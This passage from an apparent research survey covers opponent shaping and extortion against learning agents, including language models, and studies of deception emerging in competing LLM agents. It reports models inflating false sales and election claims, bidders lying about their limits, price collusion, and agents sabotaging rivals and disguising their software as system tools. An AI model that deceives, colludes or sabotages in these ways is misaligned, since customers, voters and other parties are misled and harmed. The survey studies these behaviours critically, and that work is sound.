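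If the victim always defects, both players soon defect every round and each earn 1 point per round. If it always cooperates, the extortioner still defects in 4 rounds out of 11, so the victim earns about 1.91 points per round and the extortioner about 3.73. The victim can't do better against this policy, so a naive learner that follows its own reward will learn to cooperate and give the extortioner most of the gains. Press and Dyson simulated ten such learners against an extortion factor of 5. All ten ended up cooperating fully, with 1.59 points to the extortioner's 3.94, though Press and Dyson did not prove that every learner would.

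A longer memory doesn't help the victim. But setting the factor very high can backfire, because it leaves the victim with barely more than 1 point and almost no reason to cooperate. With a factor of 1, the same family of policies includes tit-for-tat, which shares the gains equally.

Press and Dyson argue that a victim can resist if it understands that the extortioner might change its policy. The victim can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, until the extortioner offers better terms. This works only if the extortioner is watching the game. If the extortioner has left a fixed policy running, refusing loses the victim points and gains it nothing.

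### Extortioners in a population

Extortion does badly when other players are equally stubborn. An extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, so two extortioners end up defecting forever, as Adami and Hintze (2012) pointed out in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*. The same happens against tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat keeps the two long-run scores equal, and the only equal scores that fit an extortion factor of 3 are 1 and 1. In a population of tit-for-tat players, who score 3 points with each other, an extortioner would have one of the lowest scores.

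Adami and Hintze also studied a related policy that holds the other player's score at a fixed level, 2 points in their example. They matched it against Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. The policy won every match, by about 2.45 points to 2. But Pavlov players earned 3 points against each other, while the policy earned only 2 against copies of itself. When more successful strategies left more offspring, Pavlov drove the policy to extinction.

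The policy could survive if its users recognized one another and cooperated. Adami and Hintze calculate that such a group would take over a population of constant defectors if it started as more than 20 percent of the population. They expect the advantage to be short-lived, because rivals would evolve ways to counteract the recognition.

*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) shows that "generous" strategies can replace extortion in all but very small evolving populations. A generous player either shares the full reward for mutual cooperation or ends up with less than its opponent. Stewart and Plotkin started 1,000 simulated populations of 100 players with extortion strategies, and on average the populations evolved towards generous ones.

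These results explain why extortion might not spread, but an individual learner that meets an extortioner can still be exploited, and so can a person. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. The extortionate program scored higher than the generous one when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. That fits Press and Dyson's argument, since there is little point in holding out against a program that won't change its strategy.

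### What an informed player can take from a low-regret learner

Extortion works on a learner that adjusts how it responds to the last round. A learner that keeps its regret low over single moves can't be extorted, but it must defect in nearly every round, because defecting always earns more within a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Both players then get about 1 point per round, less than the 1.91 an extorted player gets.

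*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) examines how much an informed player, the "optimizer", can earn against a learner whose regret per round shrinks towards zero, as it does with regret matching and multiplicative weights. The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimizer could earn in a single round by publicly committing to a mix of moves and letting the other player choose a best response, with ties broken in the optimizer's favour.

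In the earlier game of chicken, where each driver loses 10 points in a crash, the optimizer does best by committing to drive straight. The other driver's best response is to swerve, so the Stackelberg value is 1. In the equilibrium where both drivers choose at random, each swerves 90 percent of the time and loses 0.1 on average.

Deng and colleagues proved that the optimizer can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value per round in a long game, as long as none of the learner's moves can be replaced by a mix of its other moves that always does at least as well. The optimizer keeps playing its committed mix, adjusted slightly so that the response it needs is the learner's only best response. Any other response would build up regret, so the learner must settle on the best one. This strategy requires knowing the learner's payoffs, but not which low-regret rule the learner uses.

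Sometimes the optimizer can take more. Many popular rules, including multiplicative weights, nearly always play whichever move would have earned the most so far. Deng and colleagues call them mean-based. Such a learner reacts slowly to change after a long history, and the optimizer can exploit the delay. Here is a version of their example, with the optimizer's payoff first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
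|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer does best when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2 points. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Now suppose the learner always plays the move with the highest running total, and the game lasts 1,000 rounds. The optimizer plays Top for the first half and Bottom for the second:

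| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Learner plays | Optimizer earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

After the first half, Middle has a running total of −500. Middle is the learner's best reply throughout the second half, but its total doesn't recover until the last round, so the learner never plays it. The optimizer averages 0.9 points per round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0.

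By the usual measure, the learner has nothing to regret. It earned 0 in total, and no single move played throughout would have earned more. But if it had played Middle every time it played Right, it would have earned 450 points more. Swap regret counts this kind of mistake: it measures how much a player would have gained by replacing each of its moves with another wherever it occurred. Deng and colleagues proved that an optimizer can't average more than the Stackelberg value, in the long run, if any one of these holds:

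- The learner keeps its swap regret low.
- The two players' payoffs always add up to the same constant, as in a zero-sum game.
- The learner has only two moves.

The last case follows from the first, because with only two moves, low ordinary regret guarantees low swap regret.

These limits apply to the optimizer's winnings, but the learner may still do badly. In the game of chicken, a learner with low swap regret learns to swerve against a driver who never does, and loses a point per round.

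Finding the optimizer's best plan is hard in general. A mean-based learner's behaviour depends on one running total per move, so the optimizer has to steer all those totals at once. Deng and colleagues left the problem open, and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies how hard such planning is. An optimizer that has to learn by experiment faces a further obstacle. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers learners that accept limited regret to frustrate an optimizer's exploration.

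### LOLA looks one update ahead

Deng and colleagues' optimizer calculates its plan from the payoff table. An agent with a neural network needs a rule it can follow during training. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed one, known as LOLA.

Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the parameters of two players' policies and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected rewards. Write $\nabla_1$ and $\nabla_2$ for slopes with respect to $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$. A naive learner with step size $\delta$ updates by

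$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_1V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

A LOLA learner expects its opponent to take a naive step of its own, $\Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_2V^2$, and tries to maximize its reward after that step. For a small step, this is approximately

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)\approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)+(\Delta\theta^2)^{\top}\nabla_2V^1.$$

The opponent's step depends on $\theta^1$, so the LOLA learner can influence it. Taking the slope with respect to $\theta^1$, and counting only this influence in the second term, gives the update

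$$\theta^1\leftarrow\theta^1+\delta\,\nabla_1V^1+\delta\eta\,(\nabla_2V^1)^{\top}\,\nabla_1\nabla_2V^2.$$

In the new term, $\nabla_2V^1$ measures how much the learner's value changes with the opponent's parameters, and $\nabla_1\nabla_2V^2$ measures how the learner's parameters change the opponent's next step.

Matching pennies is a simple test case. The matcher's payoff is $xy$ and the mismatcher's is $-xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are their biases towards heads. For the matcher, the new term is $-\delta\eta x$. If both players use LOLA, the updates are

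$$x\leftarrow x+\delta(y-\eta x),\qquad y\leftarrow y-\delta(x+\eta y).$$

Each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by $(1-\delta\eta)^2+\delta^2$. With $\delta=0.1$ and $\eta=0.5$ that factor is 0.9125, so the players spiral inwards. For naive learners with the same step size it is 1.01, so they drift outwards. The pull towards equilibrium arises because the opponent can exploit a bias towards heads at the next update. Foerster and colleagues found the same pattern in repeated matching pennies with exact slopes, where pairs of LOLA learners played the equilibrium about 99 percent of the time and naive pairs never did.

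In the prisoner's dilemma, looking ahead isn't enough to produce cooperation. Suppose two players each cooperate with a fixed probability and ignore earlier rounds. With the payoffs from before, LOLA's extra term for a player that cooperates with probability $p$ is $-\delta\eta(4-p)$, which pushes the player harder towards defecting. Cooperation can benefit a player only if the opponent's policy rewards it in later rounds.

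Foerster and colleagues therefore gave each player separate probabilities for the first round and for each possible outcome of the previous one. In their version, mutual cooperation scores −1 each and mutual defection −2 each, while a lone defector scores 0 and the other player −3. The average scores were:

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Naive against naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
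| LOLA against naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA against LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Two LOLA learners mostly ended up playing tit-for-tat. Against a naive learner, LOLA got more reward than its opponent, but the naive learner also did better than it would have against another naive learner.

LOLA needs its opponent's parameters and reward, treats the opponent as a naive learner with a known step size, and looks only one update ahead. Foerster and colleagues tested it with and without access to the opponent's parameters in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue player collect coins. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of their colour. LOLA learners with access to each other's parameters took their own colour about 80 percent of the time. When they had to estimate those parameters from past play, the figure fell to about 60 percent, not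 far above the 50 percent expected from a player that ignores colour.

LOLA's assumption of a naive opponent is wrong when two LOLA learners play each other. This did no harm in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a version of chicken where each driver loses 100 points in a crash, they averaged −85.96. Each kept driving straight because it predicted that the other would learn to swerve. *COLA* (2022) calls such behaviour "arrogant" and proposes a method that makes each learner's assumptions match what the other does. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to the same prediction that the opponent will adapt. Its method restores a term that Foerster and colleagues had left out of the slope. According to *LOQA* (2024), this method blends LOLA with a more stable rule that has strong convergence guarantees.

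### A game over the opponent's updates

Model-free opponent shaping, or M-FOS, looks much further ahead. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, treat the opponent's whole course of learning as a game in which each turn is an episode of the original game:

1. The shaper sees both players' latest policies, or a record of how they played, and chooses its policy for the next episode.
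2. The two players play the episode, and the shaper's reward for the turn is its total reward in that episode.
3. The opponent updates its policy by its own learning rule, and the next turn begins.

After a fixed number of turns, which was 100 in the small games, the opponent starts again from a new random policy. The shaper learns to maximize

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}V^1(\theta^1_t,\theta^2_t),$$

so it will accept a poor result now if this moves the opponent towards a policy it can exploit later. It needs no formula for the opponent's learning rule, since it discovers the effects by trial and error.

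In the prisoner's dilemma with Foerster and colleagues' payoffs, the average scores were:

| M-FOS against | M-FOS | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Itself | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The shaper played tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperated, then alternated between extortion and outright defection. The learner's updates always came too late, so it averaged less than the −2 it could have guaranteed by defecting every time. Extortion alone could not have pushed its score that low.

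When Lu and colleagues gave the opponent a best response to the shaper's next policy in advance, the shaper could no longer exploit this delay. Instead, it learned a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion, which nobody had built in, and averaged −0.71.

Foerster and colleagues found that a player who looked one level deeper gained nothing against LOLA, but they left open whether a broader search could exploit it. M-FOS's result against LOLA shows that a broader search can, though not easily. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two search methods and reported the better result for each pairing. With the other method, M-FOS and LOLA cooperated, scoring −1.03 and −1.02.

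M-FOS also won 0.20 per round from naive learners in matching pennies by steering them around the equilibrium and anticipating their next moves. This is consistent with the limit that Deng and colleagues proved for zero-sum games, because that limit applies to learners whose regret becomes negligible over a long game, and the naive learners took large fixed steps for only 100 updates. A learner with a better learning rule would have been harder to exploit.

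In the game of chicken, the agent that first committed to driving straight won. M-FOS averaged 0.97 against naive learners but lost to LOLA, scoring −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87, because LOLA started driving straight after only one update. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS choose its opening policy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

To get two M-FOS agents to cooperate, Lu and colleagues had to train each one only against naive learners at first, then gradually have it play the other M-FOS agent more often. The pair ended up playing something close to tit-for-tat. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) treats training against naive learners and training in self-play as separate algorithms, of which the first commonly leads to exploitation and the second to reciprocity. The shaper's training partners thus largely determine whether it exploits others or cooperates with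 them.

### Shaping a language model

M-FOS uses one network to play the game and another to steer the opponent. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplified this to a single network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the idea to language models, which can keep that memory as text in the prompt.

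The ShapeLLM method trains one agent, the shaper, against a naive learner in trials of five episodes, each with 20 rounds of a two-move game. The naive learner sees only the last round and updates after every episode. The shaper also sees a running count of every outcome in the trial so far, such as how often both players have cooperated. It updates only at the end of the trial, to increase its total reward over all five episodes. The shaper therefore sees how its opponent's behaviour changes over several updates.

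Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They answered with a single token for their move and wrote no reasoning. After training, each pair played 100 test games. The average payoffs per round were:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
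| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 points instead of 5, and the other payoffs are as before. An extortioner could get at most 3.67 from a victim that had no reason to switch to defecting. The shaper got more because its opponent kept cooperating with a player that almost always defected, though the opponent could have earned about 1 point by defecting too. The shaper first lowered its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while so that the opponent would keep cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. By then the opponent may have tried defecting too rarely to discover that it earned more, although Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test this.

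In chicken, when one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. Two naive learners always settled on one of these unequal outcomes, so they averaged 2 each over ten runs. The shaper ended up as the driver who went straight while the other swerved every time.

The matching pennies result looks the most dramatic, but it may be due more to this particular learner than to shaping. At their normal learning rate, naive models in this game settled on predictable moves instead of mixing them. The researchers therefore cut the rate to a tenth, below the shaper's, which made the naive models easier to outpace.

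Other checks support the claim that the shapers influenced what their opponents learned. The shapers did about as well when the opponents started with different tendencies to cooperate, and when the researchers reworded the prompts. The researchers also gave one of two naive learners a running count of outcomes within the current episode. That learner gained nothing from the count in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, it seemed to benefit, but when the researchers changed the opponent's starting policy, it always ended up with the worse outcome.

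### Shaping that helps both players

The same method can lead an opponent to a better result for both sides. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 points each if both hunt a stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 if the other hunts the stag and 1 if both hunt hares, while a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting the stag is the best response to a partner who does the same, but a naive learner will go for the hare if its partner seems likely to do so. Two naive models both ended up hunting hares in 90 percent of runs and averaged 1.30 points. With a shaper, which maximized only its own reward, every run settled on the stag and both players averaged 3.96.

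In the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues had to change the shaper's reward to get both agents to cooperate. They gave the shaper 6 points for mutual cooperation instead of 3, without changing the opponent's payoffs. The opponent could still gain by defecting against a cooperator, but the pair learned to cooperate in every run, with average payoffs of 5.88 for the shaper and 2.86 for the opponent. They also tried rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but it then cooperated while the opponent defected. A shaper with that reward loses less when its opponent exploits it, so it has less incentive to make the opponent cooperate.

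### From small games to deployed systems

Nearly all these experiments use games with two moves. Against a learner that keeps its regret low, an optimizer can sometimes exceed the Stackelberg value when there are three moves, but not when there are two. A language model can produce far more than three replies, and it can negotiate, threaten or make false promises, which the single-token models could not. In these respects, the small games may understate how much an opponent could gain by manipulating a model's learning.

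These experiments also make shaping unusually easy. The victim learns from nobody else, so the shaper controls all its experience. Each user of a commercial model that learns from millions of people would have much less influence, unless many acted together. M-FOS was also trained against a long series of learners, each starting from a new random policy, which an outsider could do only with a good copy of the victim's training process. Many deployed models don't update from their conversations, so an opponent can exploit only what they already do. The risk is greater for agents that keep learning from a few regular partners, such as automated buyers and sellers that deal with each other every day.

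There is some evidence that an agent can protect itself by taking its opponent's learning into account. LOLA learners avoid the mutual defection that naive learners fall into, and a second-order version of LOLA could not exploit them. But M-FOS exploited them by planning further ahead. The models trained with Advantage Alignment resisted new opponents, but the opponents were naive learners and the models were frozen. Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS against the partners it had trained with, not against a new shaper trained to beat the finished agent.

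Low swap regret offers firmer protection because it limits the optimizer's average winnings whatever plan it follows. However, the proof covers a learner that chooses from a fixed list of moves, and nobody knows how to give a large language model the same guarantee over everything it might write. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested one shaper against one naive learner, so it is also unclear whether two language models trying to shape each other would learn to cooperate, as the M-FOS agents did, or crash, as the two LOLA drivers did.

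## Deception learned by language models that compete

A small model that had trained against GPT-5 nano learned to mislead its opponent about the rules of a game. Agents can also win by misleading whoever chooses between them. Sellers, candidates and bidders compete to be chosen by someone who often can't check what they say, so an agent can win without finding any weakness in its rival. If training for sales or votes teaches a model to mislead its audience, the winning model is gaming its reward, which is a failure regardless of what happens to the loser.

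Whether an experiment can show that competition teaches deception depends on what changed during it. Training changes a model's weights, but an agent can also learn by rewriting its own instructions after a loss, while its weights stay the same. In many experiments neither the weights nor the instructions change, so a false statement shows only how the model behaves in a competition.

### Training on the messages that won

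El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay truthful. Each of the three tasks had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

For each training item, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated customers, voters or readers each compared the two, gave their thoughts and picked one. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, played all twenty, using a different biography for each. The simulated people saw only the messages, not the source.

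One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to reproduce whichever message the majority preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict what each audience member had thought. GPT-4o, a larger model, then compared the finished models' messages with the source items and flagged the misleading ones. The results below are averages of three such comparisons, and each pair of figures lists rejection fine-tuning first and text feedback second.

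| Task and model | Win rate against the original model | Flagged as false before training | Flagged as false after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1%, 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.4%, 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3%, 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.4%, 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4%, 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.0%, 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2%, 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4%, 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4%, 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.0%, 4.8% |
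| Social media, Llama | 52.8%, 52.4% | 7.8% | 6.6%, 5.5% |

The best-known figures from this study are a 6.3 percent increase in sales with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in vote share with 22.3 percent more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even 50 percent, while the increases in deception are relative to low starting rates. Each pair combines results from two different training runs. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in sales produced only 5.7 percent more deceptive pitches, and the 14.0 percent comes from the Llama model trained with text feedback. A Llama model gained the 4.9 points in vote share, but the 22.3 percent increase in disinformation comes from a Qwen model that gained 2.4 points. Only the social media figures, a 7.5-point gain with 188.6 percent more disinformation, come from a single model.

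The 14.0 percent increase in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches in three passes. In the first, it flagged 1.76 percent of the original model's pitches and 2.73 percent of the trained model's. In each of the other two, it flagged 2.54 percent of both models' pitches.

The election results are more convincing. Both models made 13 to 16 more false statements per 1,024 after either kind of training. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where text feedback raised the number of false ones from about 17 to 49 per 1,024, and the three passes gave similar results. But Llama's false posts fell from about 80 to 57 while its win rate rose, so a model can become more popular without posting more falsehoods.

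### What the winning messages teach

A short calculation helps to explain Qwen's result. Suppose a share $f$ of the original model's messages are false, and a false message beats an honest one with probability $w$. When the model writes two messages and the trainer keeps the winner, the share of false messages among those kept is

$$f^2+2f(1-f)\,w\;\approx\;2wf\quad\text{for small } f.$$

If the audience is indifferent, $w$ is one half and the share of false messages stays the same. If false messages always win, the share almost doubles. Qwen's share of false posts more than doubled under both methods, so the model can't simply have copied the proportion in its training examples. It may have learned a vivid, specific style that leads to more errors.

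An audience that can't see the source rewards an attractive detail whether or not it is true. El and Zou's examples fit this explanation. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. The study measured false statements but didn't test whether the models knew they were false.

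It also compared the trained models with the originals, but not with models fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages. The second comparison would show how much of the change came from selecting winners and how much from fine-tuning itself.

When El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described by demographics such as age, sex, education and income instead of biographies, the trained models again won more often. Llama's misleading pitches rose from 2.4 to 3.6 percent with text feedback, and this time every pass showed an increase. That is better evidence of deceptive selling than the 14.0 percent figure. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and Llama's false posts fell again. Populist rhetoric, which the study also counts as misalignment, rose in every comparison with both audiences, though a populist statement isn't necessarily false.

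People may not share the preferences of simulated customers, so El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to human participants. The participants preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, almost the same as the simulated customers' 55.9 percent. The simulation was therefore a good guide to which description people would prefer at first sight, but it didn't test what happens when customers discover that a claim is false, return the product and leave a bad review.

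False claims probably explain only part of the extra sales. GPT-4o flagged such claims in 2.6 percent of the trained model's pitches. Even if each of those pitches won a sale that would otherwise have been lost, they would account for less than half of the gain of about 6 points.

That estimate depends on the automated judge. In a check against human labels, the judge, GPT-4o, flagged eight of ten misleading pitches and none of the ten honest ones. But ten honest pitches are too few to rule out a 1 percent false-alarm rate, which would be enough to produce over 40 percent of the flags on the original Llama model's pitches.

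El and Zou warn that market competition could become a race to the bottom, but their experiment didn't test this. During training, the model's messages competed only with each other, and in the tests the rival was a fixed model. The experiment therefore can't show whether two sellers that kept learning from each other's success would become steadily less honest.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

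Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) claim in *Evolving Deception* that deception emerges when agents revise their strategies under competition. Their agents bid for work in 50 scenarios. In one, a client wants an online shop built within 14 days for at most $5,000. The cheaper bidder needs 21 days, and the faster one charges at least $6,500. Each bidder knows its own limits, but the client knows only what the bidders say.

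Six models took part: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2, Qwen3-Max-Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. After a bidding session, one of the two bidders reflected on the result and rewrote its strategy once. GPT-4o played the client and also acted as auditor, comparing each statement with the bidder's true profile. These are the results when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception:

| Bidder | Sessions with a false claim, before | After | Turns with a false claim, before | After |
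|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% | 64% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 96% | 54% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 88% | 94% | 52% | 68% |
| Kimi K2 | 88% | 92% | 44% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 90% | 36% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 84% | 92% | 40% | 60% |

Every model made false claims in at least 84 percent of sessions before revision, so revision did not introduce the deception. It added only two to four such sessions in 50. The scenarios also encouraged false claims from the start, because neither bidder could meet all the requirements and the client was instructed to consider whether each bidder had explicitly promised to do so.

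Revision may still have made false claims more frequent, but the "before" figures are a poor baseline. They match the results of a different format, in which each bidder made a single proposal. With one turn per session, the share of turns with a false claim should equal the share of sessions with one, but GPT-5's reported figures are 64 percent of turns and 94 percent of sessions. The win rates in that format are also puzzling, because the two bidders' rates add up to only 4 to 12 percent even though the client had to name a winner.

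A fairer comparison is with multi-turn debates in which no model revised its strategy. There, GPT-5 made false claims in 34 percent of its turns against Gemini and 38 percent against Grok, compared with 78 percent after revising. Gemini, Qwen and Kimi, in the same role, also made false claims less often without revision. The opponents weren't always the same, so this is only moderate evidence that one revision made false claims more frequent. It's less clear that revision helped the bidders win. Kimi won 32 percent of sessions after revising, compared with 16 percent against DeepSeek and 80 percent against Qwen without revising.

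Ying and colleagues also call deception "evolutionarily stable", meaning that no rival strategy could spread through a population that uses it, but having one bidder revise its strategy once can't test that claim.

These false claims are unlikely to be mistakes, since each bidder's instructions included its true costs and deadlines. In a smaller test with three models and ten scenarios, where the instructions allowed deception, Gemini's reflections contained an explicit decision to deceive 80 percent of the time and Qwen's 60 percent. The automated auditor, GPT-4o, is also better validated than many. Two human experts reviewed 50 sessions, and GPT-4o agreed with them on the winner in 96 percent and closely matched their judgments about which turns were deceptive.

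### False claims in a simulated market

A longer simulation can show whether agents deceive when nobody trains them to win or asks them to revise a strategy. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studies Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the company Andon Labs. Several agents, usually four, each manage a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year. They set prices, buy stock, watch their rivals' prices and exchange emails, goods and money. They are instructed to make a profit, and the instructions don't mention deception.

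The study covers 2,583 emails from 13 models in 20 runs. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, first classified each email, and a program then checked factual claims against the simulator's records. By this method, 12.6 percent of the emails were misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. About 65 percent of the misaligned emails contained false claims, and about 21 percent involved collusion. In one email, an agent proposed that rivals all charge $2.50 for standard snacks and drinks.

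Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. Another automated judge checked summaries of the agents' reasoning, where available, for signs of intent to deceive. It found none in the 131 emails flagged for false claims. Judges from two other model families found intent in 4 of 127 and 5 of 105. All the judges could have missed some intent because they did not see the full reasoning. The main judge also found 69 emails that had passed the content checks but whose senders' reasoning showed knowing misrepresentation. The 12.6 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often the agents lied.

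Agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their bank records, and in 73 percent of cases the agent making the claim had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. In those cases, the false claim was either careless or deliberate.

Li and colleagues also looked at when misaligned emails were more likely:

- **After a misaligned email from the same rival,** the odds were 1.65 times as high. If an email otherwise had a 12 percent chance of being misaligned, this would raise it to about 18 percent.
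- **When the sender was low on stock,** the odds were 1.58 times as high, although this association was weaker with the other judges.
- **As the year went on,** the odds fell by about 10 percent every 30 days.

Deception declined over time, whereas one would expect it to increase if the agents had been learning that it pays. The decline also appeared when the researchers compared each agent with its own earlier behavior, so it wasn't only because dishonest agents went bankrupt and dropped out.

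Stronger models showed no sign of singling out weaker ones. A model's profit when it ran a business without competitors, the measure of strength, didn't predict how often it sent misaligned emails or to whom. But the test was not very sensitive. Depending on the judge, the estimates were compatible with a larger gap in strength doing anything from cutting the odds of a misaligned email by more than half to multiplying them by two and a half. The model that exploited GPT-5 nano had practised against it, while these agents had no such training, so the two results don't conflict.

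The main judge probably missed many misaligned emails. In a check of 50 emails, the person who wrote the definitions labelled seven as misaligned, and the judge caught only four of those. Repeating the full evaluation with the two other judges gave similar overall rates of 11.5 and 10.4 percent, but all three judges could have missed the same emails. All the runs in the sample were competitive, so the study can't show how much of the misalignment was caused by competition.

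### Broken promises

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, separated false announcements from mistakes more directly. They had GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 play six games of ten rounds each in groups of five. In every round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced its move to the others, and then chose what to do. It also rated its trust in each of the others and saw those ratings when planning the next round.

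In groups of identical models, agents broke between 0 and 98.6 percent of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. Where they did so most often, they had already planned more than 90 percent of those breaks in private. But each agent had instructions to plan its move and its announcement separately and to maximize its own outcome, which may have suggested that its move could differ from its announcement.

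Agents sometimes broke promises without hurting anyone. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains at the others' expense by ordering an expensive meal. Each gets 3 points if everyone orders a cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders an expensive one. In 97 percent of cases, GPT-5.2 agents announced a cheap meal and ordered an expensive one, and they averaged 2.00 points. Llama agents announced an expensive meal and ordered a cheap one in 98 percent of cases, and they averaged 2.99.

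Experience within a game could make agents more honest or less. Claude broke all its promises in the first round of the diner's dilemma but only 6 percent in the second, and between 12 and 28 percent after that. GPT-5.2 became less reliable in the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone loses unless somebody agrees to make a sacrifice. Its rate of broken promises rose from 10 percent to more than 30 percent. Because their weights didn't change, the agents were responding to their memory of the game.

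Llama did worse in mixed groups. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points in the diner's dilemma, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Llama tended to order a cheap meal when the others said they would, but the others then ordered expensive ones. When GPT-5.2 and Claude played together, they lied about 90 percent of the time in the first round and not at all by the fourth, but they ordered expensive meals throughout instead of cooperating.

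Shi and colleagues warn against treating their rates as estimates for deployed systems. The warning is reasonable because the rates differ hugely between games, which also makes it hard to call any of the three models simply honest or deceptive.

### Collusion and sabotage

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents whose goals conflict. In a pricing game, three to eight sellers with identical costs each tried to maximize their own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list.

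Matching a public price doesn't require deceiving anybody. It may also have been easy for these agents, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. Competition between copies can therefore benefit the sellers at their customers' expense.

The clearest deception came from an experiment in which no agent had been told to compete. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others. Their tasks conflicted, and copies of every model tested began to sabotage the others' work. Some disguised their own software as another agent's or as a harmless system tool.

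These conflicts ended very differently depending on the model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of 120 runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Even some of the most capable models locked the others out before undoing the damage and agreeing to a truce.

Anthropic did not train the models on these tasks or measure an overall rate of deception. The results show that agents can deceive one another while pursuing ordinary goals, even without a reward for winning. They can't show whether competitive training would make this more common.

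### Remedies

Telling a model to be honest is the simplest remedy, but it had mixed results in these studies. El and Zou instructed their models to stay truthful, but the models still made more false statements after training. In the small bidding test, Ying and colleagues told some agents not to lie when they revised their strategies. These agents made false claims in about 40 percent of turns, compared with up to 82 percent for agents that revised freely. But two of the three models made more false claims in total, over five per session instead of fewer than four. Ying and colleagues interpret this increase as more intense rhetoric, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

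The same test only weakly supports the paper's argument that honesty is a fragile strategy. Agents took a strategy from one scenario and used it in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every time after guidance to deceive, and Qwen won 67 percent of the time after guidance to be honest. Unrevised agents won only 11 to 22 percent of the time, so the honesty-guided strategy also carried over fairly well.

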